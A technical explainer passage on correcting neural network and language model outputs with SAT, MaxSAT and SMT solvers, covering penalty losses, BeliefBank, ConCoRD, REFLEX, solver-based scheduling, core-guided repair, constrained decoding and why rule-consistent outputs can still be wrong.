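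Their loss pushes the network to change predictions that break a clause and to become more confident in clauses it already satisfies. It also penalizes the network for failing to draw conclusions that known facts force, such as that a cell can't hold a 9 if another cell in its row does. The loss uses operations on large tables of numbers, which graphics processors do quickly, so the method scales better than those that call a symbolic solver during training. But the loss is only a penalty, so it doesn't guarantee that predictions on new inputs will follow the rules.

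### Does the benefit disappear in larger networks?

A larger network usually learns more of the rules from its examples, so it should leave less for a solver to correct. Ledaguenel and colleagues tested this by training networks of many sizes on three tasks and measuring exact-match accuracy:

- handwritten digits, with the rule that each image has exactly one of ten labels;
- 60,000 small photographs with 100 narrow classes, such as crocodile, and 20 broader ones, such as reptile;
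- photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with 100 classes and their broader categories, 271 labels in all.

At each network size, the experiments compared an ordinary network with three others. One was trained with a loss term that penalized breaking the rules, one used the rules in both training and inference, and one used them only at inference. The two methods that enforced the rules at inference clearly beat the two that didn't, on all three tasks and at every size. The gains tended to shrink as the networks grew, but levelled off above zero.

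The gains shrink as a network improves because the formula for exact-match accuracy caps them at the share of raw predictions that break a rule, and that share falls. It is harder to predict how large the gain will be once it levels off, since that depends on how many inconsistent predictions remain and how often the solver repairs them completely.

The digits are weak evidence for correction. When exactly one label must be true, the most probable valid output is the label with the highest score, which any ordinary digit classifier returns anyway. The photographs are a better test, but their rules only describe a hierarchy of categories and which categories exclude each other. The networks were also small compared with today's largest models. In Buleshnyi and colleagues' artificial tasks, a network without access to the rules had the best accuracy, which suggests that using the rules may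 not improve accuracy in every comparison between different networks.

Networks trained with the rules, as well as corrected by them at inference, learned faster, but most of their advantage disappeared by the end of training. The advantage was also smaller for larger networks, so an engineer with a large network and enough computing time would lose little accuracy by applying the rules only at inference.

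### Penalties and correction push in opposite directions

Training with a penalty and training with the rules enforced at the network's output treat violations in opposite ways. The violation for one input is −log P(valid outputs). A penalty adds this to the ordinary loss, so training reduces violations. If the rules are enforced during training, the loss is computed after correction and equals the ordinary loss minus the violation.

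In the second case, the network is not penalized for giving probability to invalid outputs, because the final step removes them. It can use all its capacity to distinguish between valid answers. Such a network might predict poorly without the solver but very well with it. *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* concludes that the network that performs best with correction is generally not the one that performs best without it. If the rules are sound and there is enough data, training with the rules enforced reaches a loss at least as low as adding them after training.

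A penalty has the different advantage of also working on unlabelled examples. It rules out networks that often break the rules, so training needs fewer labelled examples to choose among the rest. But it also favours networks that follow the rules over networks that are accurate. If the most accurate network breaks rules 10% of the time and the one that breaks them least does so 2% of the time, a penalty of strength 0.5 could raise the error by up to 0.5 × 8 = 4 percentage points.

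The methods can also interfere with each other when the rules are sometimes wrong. Suppose 10% of true answers break a rule, but the network could learn never to break it. Wang, He and colleagues' condition then implies that correction can't reduce the loss if the penalty has a strength of 10 or more, because the network already breaks the rule less often than the true answers do. This problem doesn't arise with sound rules, which fits the good ranking of the combined versions on the road scenes.

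### When separate training is enough

In *Learning and Inference over Constrained Output* (2005), Punyakanok, Roth and colleagues compared adding the rules after training with enforcing them during training. They concluded that training with the rules is better when the separate classifiers are hard to learn, but that the difference may appear only after many examples.

Two bounds on the error, which *ILP CCM Tutorial NAACL10* reproduces, show why:

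separate training: error ≤ e + √((d log m + log(1/δ)) / m)

training with the rules: error ≤ √((cd log m + c²d + log(1/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of training examples, d the number of input features, c the number of labels in each output, and 1 − δ the probability that each bound holds. The term e is the lowest error that separate classifiers could reach with unlimited data. The bound for training with the rules has no e, because the analysis assumes that this method can reach zero error with enough data. But its square root term is larger, because the method has to learn all the labels together.

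With 100 features, five labels, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 examples, the bound for training with the rules is 0.29 and the other bound is e + 0.11, so training with the rules has the better bound only if e exceeds about 18%. With a million examples, the bounds are 0.10 and e + 0.04, and the threshold falls to 6%. These are upper limits, not forecasts, but they show that the answer depends on how hard the labels are to predict and how much data there is.

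An experiment by Roth and Yih, which the tutorial also describes, shows how much a weak classifier can gain. The task was to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. One model labelled the words as a sequence, taking neighbouring labels into account, and a much simpler one labelled each part of the sentence separately.

| Model | Score without rules | Score with rules | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
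| Sequence model, rules added afterwards | 66.46 | 71.94 | 48 |
| Sequence model, rules used in training | – | 69.82 | 145 |
| Simple separate classifier, rules added afterwards | 58.15 | 74.49 | 0.8 |

The simple classifier was the least accurate model without the rules and the most accurate with them, and it trained about 180 times faster than the model that used the rules in training. The rules improved the sequence model less because it had already learned some of the structure they describe. A network's accuracy before correction can therefore be a poor guide to which network will be most accurate afterward. These were linear models with hand-designed features, so the gains may be larger or smaller for neural networks.

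### Training through the solver

All these comparisons assume there are labels for the things the network has to recognise. Sometimes only the final answer is labelled, which leaves no trained predictions to correct afterwards. In *Learning Modulo Theories*, Fredrikson, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. Their SMTLayer puts an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver inside the network. These solvers extend SAT solvers to rules about numbers and other kinds of data.

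The network reads each image as a digit in binary, and the solver adds the two digits. Suppose the images show 3 and 5, and the network reads 3 and 6. The solver returns 9, but the label is 8. The layer fixes the sum at 8 and uses the solver to find which of the network's bits can't all be right. The last bit of 3 is 1 and the last bit of 6 is 0, so their sum must be odd, but 8 is even. The layer pushes both bits the other way and leaves the rest alone. The push on the 3 is a mistake, but over many pairs such mistakes should largely cancel out. The solver doesn't need to be differentiable, because the layer builds the training signal from the solver's answer.

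| Task | Ordinary network | With SMTLayer |
|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, trained only on pairs of equal digits | 10.0% | 98.1% |
| Adding digits, trained on all pairs | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Solving ax + b = c, first version | 24.1% | 98.2% |
| Solving ax + b = c, whole equation in one image | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| Handwritten Sudoku, a tenth of the training boards | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Handwritten Sudoku, all the training boards | 0.0% | 79.1% |

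Adding the rules raised accuracy by almost 90 points when the training examples covered only a tenth of the possible digit pairs, and by almost nothing when they covered all of them. An ordinary network trained only on 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 can't learn what 3 + 4 is. The solver already has the rules of addition, so the network only has to learn to read digits.

The one failure occurred on equations given to the network as a single image. In training, a and b were always the same digit, and the network learned this pattern instead of learning to read each digit separately. The formulas inside the layer were correct, but they couldn't fix this problem.

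Training through the solver is also slow. One pass through the data took about 75 seconds for digit addition, compared with 7 for the ordinary network, and about 20 minutes for Sudoku, compared with 27 seconds. Where labelled digits are available, training a digit classifier separately can give better results. Mulamba and colleagues trained one beforehand, and their joint inference solved 92.9% of boards on the same Sudoku benchmark, compared with 79.1% for SMTLayer.

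### Little data, or rules with exceptions

A more recent comparison, in *DisjunctiveNet* (2026), supports the idea that rules help most when data are scarce. Networks learned to identify types of blood cell from gene activity. The rules, drawn from biology, require that if certain marker genes are active enough, at least one of the associated cell types gets a high enough probability. The researchers compared an ordinary network, networks with a penalty, and networks fine-tuned with a layer that moves the output to the nearest point the rules allow.

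With few training examples, the layer predicted more accurately than the ordinary network. With more examples, the ordinary network became the most accurate, although it broke the rules much more often. A baseline that picked at random among the outputs the rules allowed obeyed them well but was much less accurate. Marker-gene rules have exceptions and sometimes contradict one another, so the result fits the theory of imperfect rules. As a network learns more from data, a rule that is sometimes wrong adds less, and always enforcing it can start to lower accuracy.

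On an artificial task in controlling a cooling system, the network with the layer was more accurate than the ordinary network at every training-set size, especially when the test conditions differed from those in training. The rules were almost never wrong on this task, because the correct outputs came from a program that followed the same rules, apart from small random changes. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary network with the layer added only at inference, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from fine-tuning with the layer.

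## Can a solver correct a language model?

The networks described so far choose from a fixed list of labels or digits, and people usually wrote the rules. A language model writes free text, which a SAT solver can't process. Something first has to turn the text into true/false statements, give each one a confidence, and supply the rules that connect them. A language model often does part of this work, and the solver can't detect mistakes it makes there.

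Language models sometimes contradict themselves. According to the 2025 survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, Meta's Llama 2 70B answered yes both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?" A solver can revise such answers directly or find a contradiction for the model to fix. It can also search for a solution to a problem that the model has translated into logic.

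### Changing the cheapest answer

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord et al., 2021) stored a model's answers to yes/no questions and corrected them with weighted MaxSAT. The model, Macaw, gave a confidence with each answer. The constraints were if-then rules such as "if something is a dog, it has a tail". Everyday rules have exceptions, so each rule was a soft constraint with its own weight.

Suppose the model answers that a poodle is a dog, with confidence 0.9, and that a poodle has no tail, with confidence 0.6. The rule about tails has a weight of 0.8. The two answers and the rule can't all hold, so the solver has three simple options:

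- change the answer about the tail, at a cost of 0.6;
- break the rule, at a cost of 0.8;
- change the answer about being a dog, at a cost of 0.9.

The solver changes the answer about the tail. (The real system first multiplies the confidences by a tuned number.) If the model had been 0.85 confident that poodles have no tails, breaking the rule would have carried the smallest penalty, and the solver would have kept both answers. Because the rules are soft, the corrected answers can still contradict one another.

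The researchers collected 2,612 rules, mostly from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and tested the system on 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants. They measured consistency as the share of rules that the answers obeyed, counting only rules whose "if" part the answers made true. The solver raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% and F1 from 69.3 to 85.8. F1 combines the share of yes answers that are right with the share of true statements that get a yes.

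The gain was large partly because Macaw's errors were mostly false yeses, which rules catch easily. Macaw answered yes to about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of its yes answers were right. For example, it answered yes to "a poodle is a bathroom". Many of the rules make two categories mutually exclusive, which exposes false yeses. When Macaw classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate, the solver dropped "vertebrate" because dropping "plant" would have conflicted with "a pine is a tree" and other answers.

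The test also favoured the method. People labelled only the starting facts for each animal or plant, and the researchers derived the other labels by applying the rules. An answer that obeys the rules is therefore more likely to match the labels than if people had checked every fact.

As the system collected more answers, its F1 rose from 72.3 after the first tenth of the questions to 85.8 after the last, although the model itself never changed. Kassner and colleagues also added earlier answers to new questions as reminders. Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the question began with a reminder that swallows are not fish. Reminders alone raised F1 to 79.5, and reminders and solver together raised it to 86.6. A wrong reminder could also cause an error. Given the reminder that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw no longer answered that a poodle is a dog.

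The solver also introduced errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed this to "a rat is a cat". Several weak rules implied that an animal that catches mice or has a tail is a cat, and together they outweighed a strong rule against this conclusion.

### Rules from another model, or from the same one

BeliefBank needs people to write or check every rule, which limits it to subjects they have prepared. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, which finds the rules using an entailment model, a second model that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

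The main model proposes one or more answers to each question. A small model rewrites each question and answer as a statement, and the entailment model compares the statements in pairs. In one example, the main model's first choice for the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia is Tbilisi. The entailment model detects a contradiction, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to the main model's second choice, Kabul.

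ConCoRD weights each answer by its log-odds, as in the MaxSAT formulation described earlier. A relation that the entailment model detects with probability q gets a weight of −log(1 − q), which is 3.0 for q = 0.95 and 0.7 for q = 0.5. ConCoRD then multiplies the answers' weights by a number β between 0 and 1, and the relations' weights by 1 − β. At β = 1 it returns the raw answers, and at β = 0 it considers only whether the answers agree. Mitchell and colleagues tuned β on separate questions.

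On BeliefBank's animals and plants, ConCoRD raised F1 from 83.1 to 91.4 for the same size of Macaw. When the researchers replaced the detected relations with BeliefBank's own rules, F1 reached only 86.2. They suggest that ConCoRD did better because it discards relations that the entailment model predicts with low confidence.

ConCoRD also improved answers to related questions about photographs, such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?" It raised one image model's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6% and a better model's from 78.4% to 80.4%. It chose between each model's top two answers. Perfect choices would have given 82.4% and 88.2%, so ConCoRD achieved less than a third of the possible gain for each model. No single entailment model was best on every task.

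REFLEX, which Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) described in *Language Models with Rationality*, gets the rules from the model that answers the questions. Suppose the question is whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth, and the model says yes to both, with more confidence in the spider. REFLEX works in four steps:

- It asks the model for reasons that would make each answer true. For the giraffe, the model offers "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal".
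- It asks the model whether it agrees with each reason, and whether the reasons imply the answer. The replies supply the weights.
- It repeats this for the reasons themselves, and adds the negation of each statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true.
- It passes everything to the MaxSAT solver RC2.

In this example the solver rejects the spider. A typical question produces more than 350 statements and 80 rules.

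The table compares the three systems. The first two rows give F1 and the last three give accuracy on multiple-choice science and reasoning questions.

| System | Source of the rules | Test | Consistency | F1 or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | People | Animals and plants | 72.5 → 96.0 | 69.3 → 85.8 |
| ConCoRD | Entailment model | Animals and plants | 83.5 → 92.0 | 83.1 → 91.4 |
| REFLEX | The same model | EntailmentBank, 339 questions | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 |
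| REFLEX | The same model | OBQA, 500 questions | 88.2 → 95.9 | 74.0 → 75.0 |
| REFLEX | The same model | QuaRTz, 784 questions | 85.7 → 96.6 | 80.2 → 80.0 |

All three systems made the answers much more consistent, but REFLEX barely changed accuracy. One likely reason is that its rules all come from the model itself, while the other two systems get rules from people or a separate entailment model, which can add information. The tests also differ, so the table isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

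Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30%, the model had left out an important rule. For example, REFLEX concluded that a person can't survive losing a lung, because the model never generated the rule that one lung is enough. In about another 30%, the solver didn't overturn a false belief from the model. About 10% involved bad rules. One was that if some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, then some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

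### Longer sets of questions

More recent work tests larger models on several related questions about the same facts. For *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) wrote 390 case files on subjects such as scheduling and access control, each with five to eight questions. For each question, the model has to label a statement as following from the file, contradicting it, or unknown.

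A language model translates each answer into logic, and a solver checks it against the file and the earlier answers. If the solver finds a contradiction, it returns an unsatisfiable core, which identifies the conflicting statements. The model then proposes a revision, which the system accepts only if the solver finds no contradiction. Among acceptable revisions, the system chooses the one that withdraws the fewest earlier answers.

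The share of question sets with no contradiction rose from 0.56 to 0.94. Checking accounted for most of this gain, and the repair step added 0.05 to 0.10. Accuracy on single questions changed little and was sometimes slightly lower than when the model reasoned step by step without a solver. The share of "unknown" answers stayed between 17% and 19%, so the model didn't avoid contradictions by answering "unknown" more often.

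Other researchers seek consistency without a solver. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) describes asking the model each question again with its answers to the other questions in the prompt, and sampling a new answer each time. This did much better than an earlier method that searched for a coherent set of answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) summarises LoCo-LMs, a 2025 method that trains the model to give high probability to answers that fit the rules. Like the training penalties described earlier, this doesn't guarantee consistency.

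### Writing the problem for a solver

When a question asks for a plan or schedule that meets many conditions at once, a language model can translate the problem into logic and leave the search to the solver. In an audit of 80 logic tasks, *SATQuest* (2025) found that when three models tried to solve MaxSAT and similar problems by themselves and failed, they had usually made up the steps of the search.

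*Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six jobs and eight time slots. Some jobs must come before others, and each has a preferred deadline. When asked for a schedule, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 put job 1 in slot 2 and job 2 in slot 5, although job 2 had to come before job 1. When it wrote a program that passed the problem to a MaxSAT solver, the resulting schedule obeyed every rule and missed only one deadline, which was impossible to meet because it required job 1 to run in the first slot and two other jobs had to come before it.

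The study, from May 2026, used 300 problems of three kinds: finding the largest set of nodes in a graph such that no two are connected, scheduling jobs, and choosing sets that together cover a list of items. An answer counted only if it obeyed every rule and was optimal. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the model answered directly, wrote an ordinary program with no solver, wrote a program that called a solver, or wrote a plan and then a program that called a solver.

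| Problem | Model | Direct | Ordinary program | Solver | Plan, then solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected nodes | GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 32 | 51 |
| Unconnected nodes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 11 | 36 | 56 |
| Scheduling | GPT-5.5 | 0 | 9 | 41 | 56 |
| Scheduling | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 14 | 44 | 59 |
| Covering a list | GPT-5.5 | 29 | 45 | 76 | 82 |
| Covering a list | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 46 | 79 | 87 |

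Asking the models to reason step by step before answering hardly helped with scheduling, where GPT-5.5 still solved none and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 1%. These models are from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better with or without a solver.

The solver in this study, RC2, is exact, so when a program runs to the end and returns a wrong schedule, the program described a different problem from the one in the text. Some of the other failures may be programs that crashed or ran past the five-minute limit. Without preferences, GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the scheduling problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 96%. On versions of the same problems with the third of three sets of preferences, they solved 20% and 36%. Translating preferences into soft clauses with the right weights seems to be harder than stating the rules.

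Planning first helped the two strongest models but often hurt the weaker ones. Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion weights, fell from 22% to 4% on scheduling. A plan helps only if the model can turn it into working code, and otherwise it adds another step where the model can make a mistake.

### Facts that the text leaves out

Even a correct translation may not give the solver enough information, because people leave out what they expect readers to know. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a children's worksheet. In the text, the arctic fox's coat turns white in winter, and the question is whether it does so because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. No rule in the text connects white with sunlight, so a solver can't reach an answer.

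The ARGOS system uses the solver to guide the search for missing rules. The solver works out the backbone, the set of facts that the text forces to be true. A language model takes one or two of these facts and proposes something that follows from them by common sense, such as "if the coat turns white, it reflects the sun". The same model scores the proposal for plausibility and relevance, and the system adds it if both scores are high enough. The solver tries again with the new rule, and the process repeats. In each round, ARGOS also samples several direct answers from the model and accepts the majority answer if enough of them agree, so the solver doesn't settle every question.

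Tests of ARGOS used true/false questions, some with part of their background information removed. SAT-LM, an earlier method that only translates the question into logic and runs a solver, got between 35% and 53% right, no better than guessing. With Llama 3 8B, ARGOS got 81% on a set of logic puzzles, compared with 71% for a majority vote among 20 answers. On QUAIL, a set of reading questions, it got 82%, compared with 68% for the vote. It did not improve on the vote where that was already right about 96% of the time. In a test on family relationships with the larger Llama 3 70B, ARGOS changed 112 wrong answers to right ones and 35 right answers to wrong ones.

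These figures exclude the problems that failed to translate. When the researchers included those problems, accuracy fell from 82% to 73% on QUAIL but only from 80% to 78% on the logic puzzles, where the text has a clearer logical structure.

### Sending the contradiction back

A translation can also add a rule that isn't in the text, or make an existing rule too strict. The solver may then report that a solvable problem has no solution. This result alone doesn't show whether the language model should correct its translation or accept that the problem is impossible.

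A minimal unsatisfiable core narrows a conflict down to a set of rules that cannot all hold, but could if any one of them were removed. Suppose a model writes four rules for a conference: Ann speaks before Ben, Ben before Carla, Carla before Ann, and Ann not at noon. No schedule satisfies all four. The simplest way to find the core is to remove one rule at a time and run the solver again. Removing the noon rule still leaves no possible schedule, so that rule stays out. Removing any one of the other three makes a schedule possible, so all three belong to the core. At least one of them must be wrong, unless the conference is impossible to arrange.

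Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, built a repair loop on this idea using clingo, a solver for a related form of logic, instead of a SAT solver. When the model's program has no solution, the system sends the core back and asks the model to correct one of the rules, or to leave them unchanged if they all match the text. It allows up to three repairs. In one example, six workers had to cover five days, and the core contained seven rules, the staffing requirement for the last day and a shift limit for each worker. The model identified its staffing requirement as stricter than the text, and its next program gave a valid roster.

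Sarkar tested the loop on 77 problems, 14 of which had no solution. The table gives the results for his main model, Google's Gemma 4 31B.

| Method | Problems right |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 74.0% |
| Solver, no repair | 84.4% |
| Solver, repair from a plain error message | 88.3% |
| Solver, repair from a core | 89.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no solver | 98.7% |

Repair from a core solved one more problem than repair from the plain error message. Without repair, all twelve failures were scheduling problems that required counting workers, and repair from a core fixed four of them.

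The core mattered much more with a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2. When told only that its program had no solution, the model tended to delete rules until the program had one. It gave false solutions to 11 of the 14 impossible problems (79%), but to only one (7%) with the core. It gave none when it answered directly, so the plain error message had caused the problem that the core mostly removed.

Step-by-step reasoning did better than any version with a solver in Sarkar's test, but it almost always failed on scheduling in the study by Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues. Sarkar accepted any schedule that obeyed the rules, and gave every system the variables and their allowed values. Orvalho and colleagues accepted only the best possible schedule. A solver seems to help most when the answer must be optimal, or when the user needs proof that no solution exists.

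The content of the feedback also mattered in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), which used an SMT solver to check a model's answers about what a machine must do. With no feedback, 55.4% of the final answers were right. Telling the model only that its answer was rejected raised this to 58.5%, listing the requirements that the answer broke raised it to 80.0%, and adding a concrete situation in which the answer fails raised it to 98.5%. The same program supplied the feedback and scored the answers, so the last figure is evidence that the model could satisfy the formal requirements, not that those requirements were right.

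A repair can remove the contradiction without doing what the user asked. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) describes a factory planner that uses cores to propose changes, which a person must approve. One request asked for a part to go to a station that the conveyor couldn't reach. In two of five runs, the system proposed setting the destination to the station where the part already was, which made the plan consistent but no longer moved the part. Another problem contained two conflicts, and the second core appeared only after the model had repaired the first conflict.

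Cores also can't reveal a missing rule. If the model leaves out the rule that Ann speaks before Ben, the solver finds a schedule and returns no core.

### Blocking invalid text during writing

Constrained decoding prevents some errors instead of correcting them. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A masking tool checks these tokens against a grammar, a formal description of the allowed text. It assigns zero probability to every token that would make the text invalid and rescales the others, so the finished text always fits the grammar.

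Widely used software already includes this method. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) name two masking tools, XGrammar and Outlines, in *The Parser Already Knows*. SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, includes both, and vLLM, a similar program, includes XGrammar.

Masking can distort the model's probabilities, because it checks only whether the text is valid so far. Özgü and colleagues give an example in which a model writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The grammar allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1. These 17 valid strings are equally likely under the model, so each should have a probability of 1/17. But masking allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 0, every later digit must be 0. Masking therefore produces 00000 half the time and each of the other 16 strings 1/32 of the time.

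A MaxSAT solver avoids the weakness of masking by comparing whole outputs. Konathala and colleagues' layer, which fixes one label at a time, has a similar weakness.

The exact remedy is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without constraints after that token, would produce valid text. After a 0, the text is valid only if the next four digits are all 0, which has a chance of 1/16. After a 1, any digits are valid, so the chance is 1. The two products are 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32. Rescaled to add up to 1, they give the correct probabilities, 1/17 and 16/17.

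Computing this chance exactly is too slow for real text, so Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate it. They collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and record which ones are valid. The small model learns to predict validity from the next token and from information that the masking tool already tracks about its place in the grammar.

They tested the method with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for short logical formulas. On 12 of them, the simplest version that used all this information came at least as close to the right probabilities as plain masking. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for a method that corrects the probabilities by repeated sampling. Results on four database queries were mixed, and plain masking was best on one. They measured how closely the outputs matched the model's own probabilities, not whether the formulas and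 queries were correct.

A grammar mostly controls the form of the text. It can require every line of a schedule to list a job and a time slot, but a rule such as "no two jobs share a slot" soon makes the grammar unmanageably large. Masking also needs access to the model's token probabilities, while a solver can check finished text from any model. A system can use both, with masking to keep the model's translation in a syntax the solver accepts. That would prevent syntax errors, but not programs that describe the wrong problem.

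## Why can a corrected output obey every rule and still be wrong?

When a language model gives a solver the wrong problem, the solver can solve it correctly and the user still gets a wrong answer. Similar failures can happen with any network because the rules may allow too many outputs, the solver may change the wrong part of the prediction, a rule may be false, or the network may misread the input.

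### The rules allow many outputs

The 243 road-scene rules still allow about 5 million (roughly 2^22) label sets for each box, so picking one takes as much information as answering about 22 yes/no questions. Without rules there would be 41 questions, one per label, so the rules settle fewer than half of them and the network has to get the rest right. Giunchiglia and colleagues point out that their list isn't complete and that more rules would narrow the choice further.

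Gao and Jiang tested what a network learns when many sets of labels fit the rules. They trained it to tell cats from birds on 24 photographs in six groups of four, giving it only the number of cats in each group (1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3). There are four ways to place one cat among four photographs, six ways to place two and four ways to place three, so (4 × 6 × 4)² = 9,216 sets of labels give the right counts, and only one of them is correct.

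One experiment tested four versions of an update rule on six sets of photographs, with four starting points for each set. All 96 runs reproduced every count, but 93 mislabelled at least one photograph. Runs that differed only in the update rule typically disagreed on 10 of the 24 labels. Ordinary training had the same problem. The standard algorithms SGD and Adam started from the same network and matched every count, yet they typically disagreed on 90 of 1,024 labels. Each extra percentage point of mislabelled training photographs lowered accuracy on new photographs by about one point.

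These networks learned from the rules, whereas a solver that corrects a finished prediction relies on the network's probabilities to choose between valid outputs.

A partial output can be wrong without breaking any rule, even when the rules allow only one complete output. *Think Before You Paint* (2026) describes a model that fills in a Sudoku one cell at a time and can't change a cell once it is filled. On puzzles with a single solution, fewer than half of its attempts still matched that solution after the first cell, although the boards had almost no rule violations. A program that only looks for duplicates would miss these errors, but a SAT solver would find that no valid grid completes the board.

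When the rules leave several reasonable repairs, a cautious system can report only what they have in common, which database researchers call a consistent answer. *Minimal-Change Integrity Maintenance Using Tuple Deletions* defines a repair as a version of the database that obeys the constraints and differs minimally from the original, and a consistent answer as one that holds in every repair. Suppose the raw prediction for a box is "traffic light, red, green". One repair drops red and the other drops green, but both keep "traffic light", so the system reports a traffic light of unknown colour and the car can slow down. This answer is less specific but doesn't depend on which colour scored slightly higher, though it is still wrong if the box contains a shop sign.

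### The smallest repair is often the wrong one

In *NeSySpec*, Basciano, Antenori and colleagues (2026) measured how often the smallest repair changes the number that is wrong. They repaired aircraft specifications, not network outputs, so their results are evidence only about the repair step. Each specification lists up to 16 numbers, such as wingspan, take-off mass and engine thrust, and the knowledge base contains 12 relations between them. They altered one number in a specification and checked whether each method could identify it.

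| Kind of error | Fewest fields changed, ties broken at random | Fewest fields changed, ties broken in favour of the truth | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that a rule check had flagged | 36.7% | 62.9% | 74.2% |
| Errors labelled without a rule check | 30.6% | 45.3% | 59.3% |

Changing the fewest fields did badly largely because of ties. If the thrust is too low for the aircraft's mass, changing either number repairs the record, and both repairs change one field. The learned method instead compares the sizes of the changes. It learns from real aircraft how much each relation normally varies, then tries moving each field on its own, up or down by a factor of up to 20. It prefers the field that needs the smallest change to make the whole record plausible.

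The errors in the top row favour the learned method because the researchers trained it on the results of the same rule check that selected those errors. The bottom row is a fairer test, and there the learned method still identified the altered field about twice as often as random tie-breaking did.

A method can find the right field and still propose the wrong value. In one example, the researchers had lowered an airliner's thrust from 192.2 to 160.2 kilonewtons. The system correctly identified thrust as the altered field but proposed 204.6. Of the 1,810 altered records behind the bottom row, 613 broke no relation, so no solver could have detected the errors.

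The preference for small repairs rests on the intuition that people and systems try to minimise their mistakes, according to *Time Series Data Cleaning* (2020), which covers the repair of sequences of measurements. The paper adds that the smallest repair is not guaranteed to restore the true value. *Consistent query answers on numerical databases under aggregate constraints* advises against relying on the smallest number of changes when the tool that collected the data is not known to be accurate. In that case, it recommends considering every repair that contains no unnecessary change.

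Assuming that the repair with the fewest changes is the most likely one is reasonable if the network's errors are rare and independent. If a digit reader is right 99% of the time, each extra misreading makes an explanation about 99 times less likely. But glare across a whole image causes many errors at once, so the correct repair may change many labels. Log-odds weights have the same weakness because they come from multiplying the probabilities of separate labels, which treats errors as independent. As a partial safeguard, the system can ask a person or take another photograph whenever the two best repairs have almost the same penalty.

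### False rules and rules with exceptions

Suppose someone adds the rule that pedestrians are never in the car's lane. A pedestrian then steps into the lane, and the network correctly detects this, with scores of 0.90 for "pedestrian", 0.97 for "in the car's lane" and 0.30 for "on the pavement". Other rules require every box to contain a road user or traffic light, and every road user to have a location.

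The repair with the lowest penalty moves the pedestrian to the pavement. Removing the lane label adds a penalty of 3.48 and adding the pavement label adds 0.85, for a total of 4.32. Relabelling the pedestrian as a cyclist, which has a score of 0.05, would add 2.20 + 2.94 = 5.14. The corrected prediction obeys every rule, but it tells the steering software that the lane is clear. According to the network's probabilities, it is 75 times less likely than the correct prediction it replaced.

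Making the rule a soft constraint can prevent this. If 2% of pedestrians in the training data are in the car's lane, the rule's log-odds weight is 3.89. Breaking the rule then has a lower penalty than changing the pedestrian's predicted location, so the solver keeps the prediction. But if the network had given "in the car's lane" a probability of only 0.90, changing the location would have a penalty of 3.04, and the solver would still change it. Leaving the rule out is safer when an exception is this dangerous.

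Leaving out rules also lets errors through. The road-scene solver will accept a cyclist who moves both towards the car and away from it, because Giunchiglia and colleagues dropped the rule against this over a few faulty labels. Counting violations doesn't show whether a rule is false or a label is faulty, so somebody has to look at the examples. This check can also improve the data, and the researchers note that written rules could help prevent labelling errors.

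*On the Relative Trust between Inconsistent Data and Inaccurate Constraints* (2012) describes a method that can repair both the data and the rules. The user limits how much of the data may change, and the method looks for the smallest change to the rules that resolves the remaining conflicts. With a limit of zero, only the rules can change, which is in effect what Giunchiglia and colleagues chose. With a higher limit, the method could correct the few faulty labels and keep the true rule.

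### Symbols attached to the wrong things

A solver works only with symbols, so the network has to attach each symbol to the right thing in the input, a problem called symbol grounding.

Wang and colleagues reported that SATNet, a network layer that learns the rules of Sudoku, solved 63.2% of handwritten boards. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) found that the training procedure scored all 81 cells against the correct grid, including the cells whose digits were given as images. This gave the digit reader a label for each image. Without those labels, SATNet failed completely at the task.

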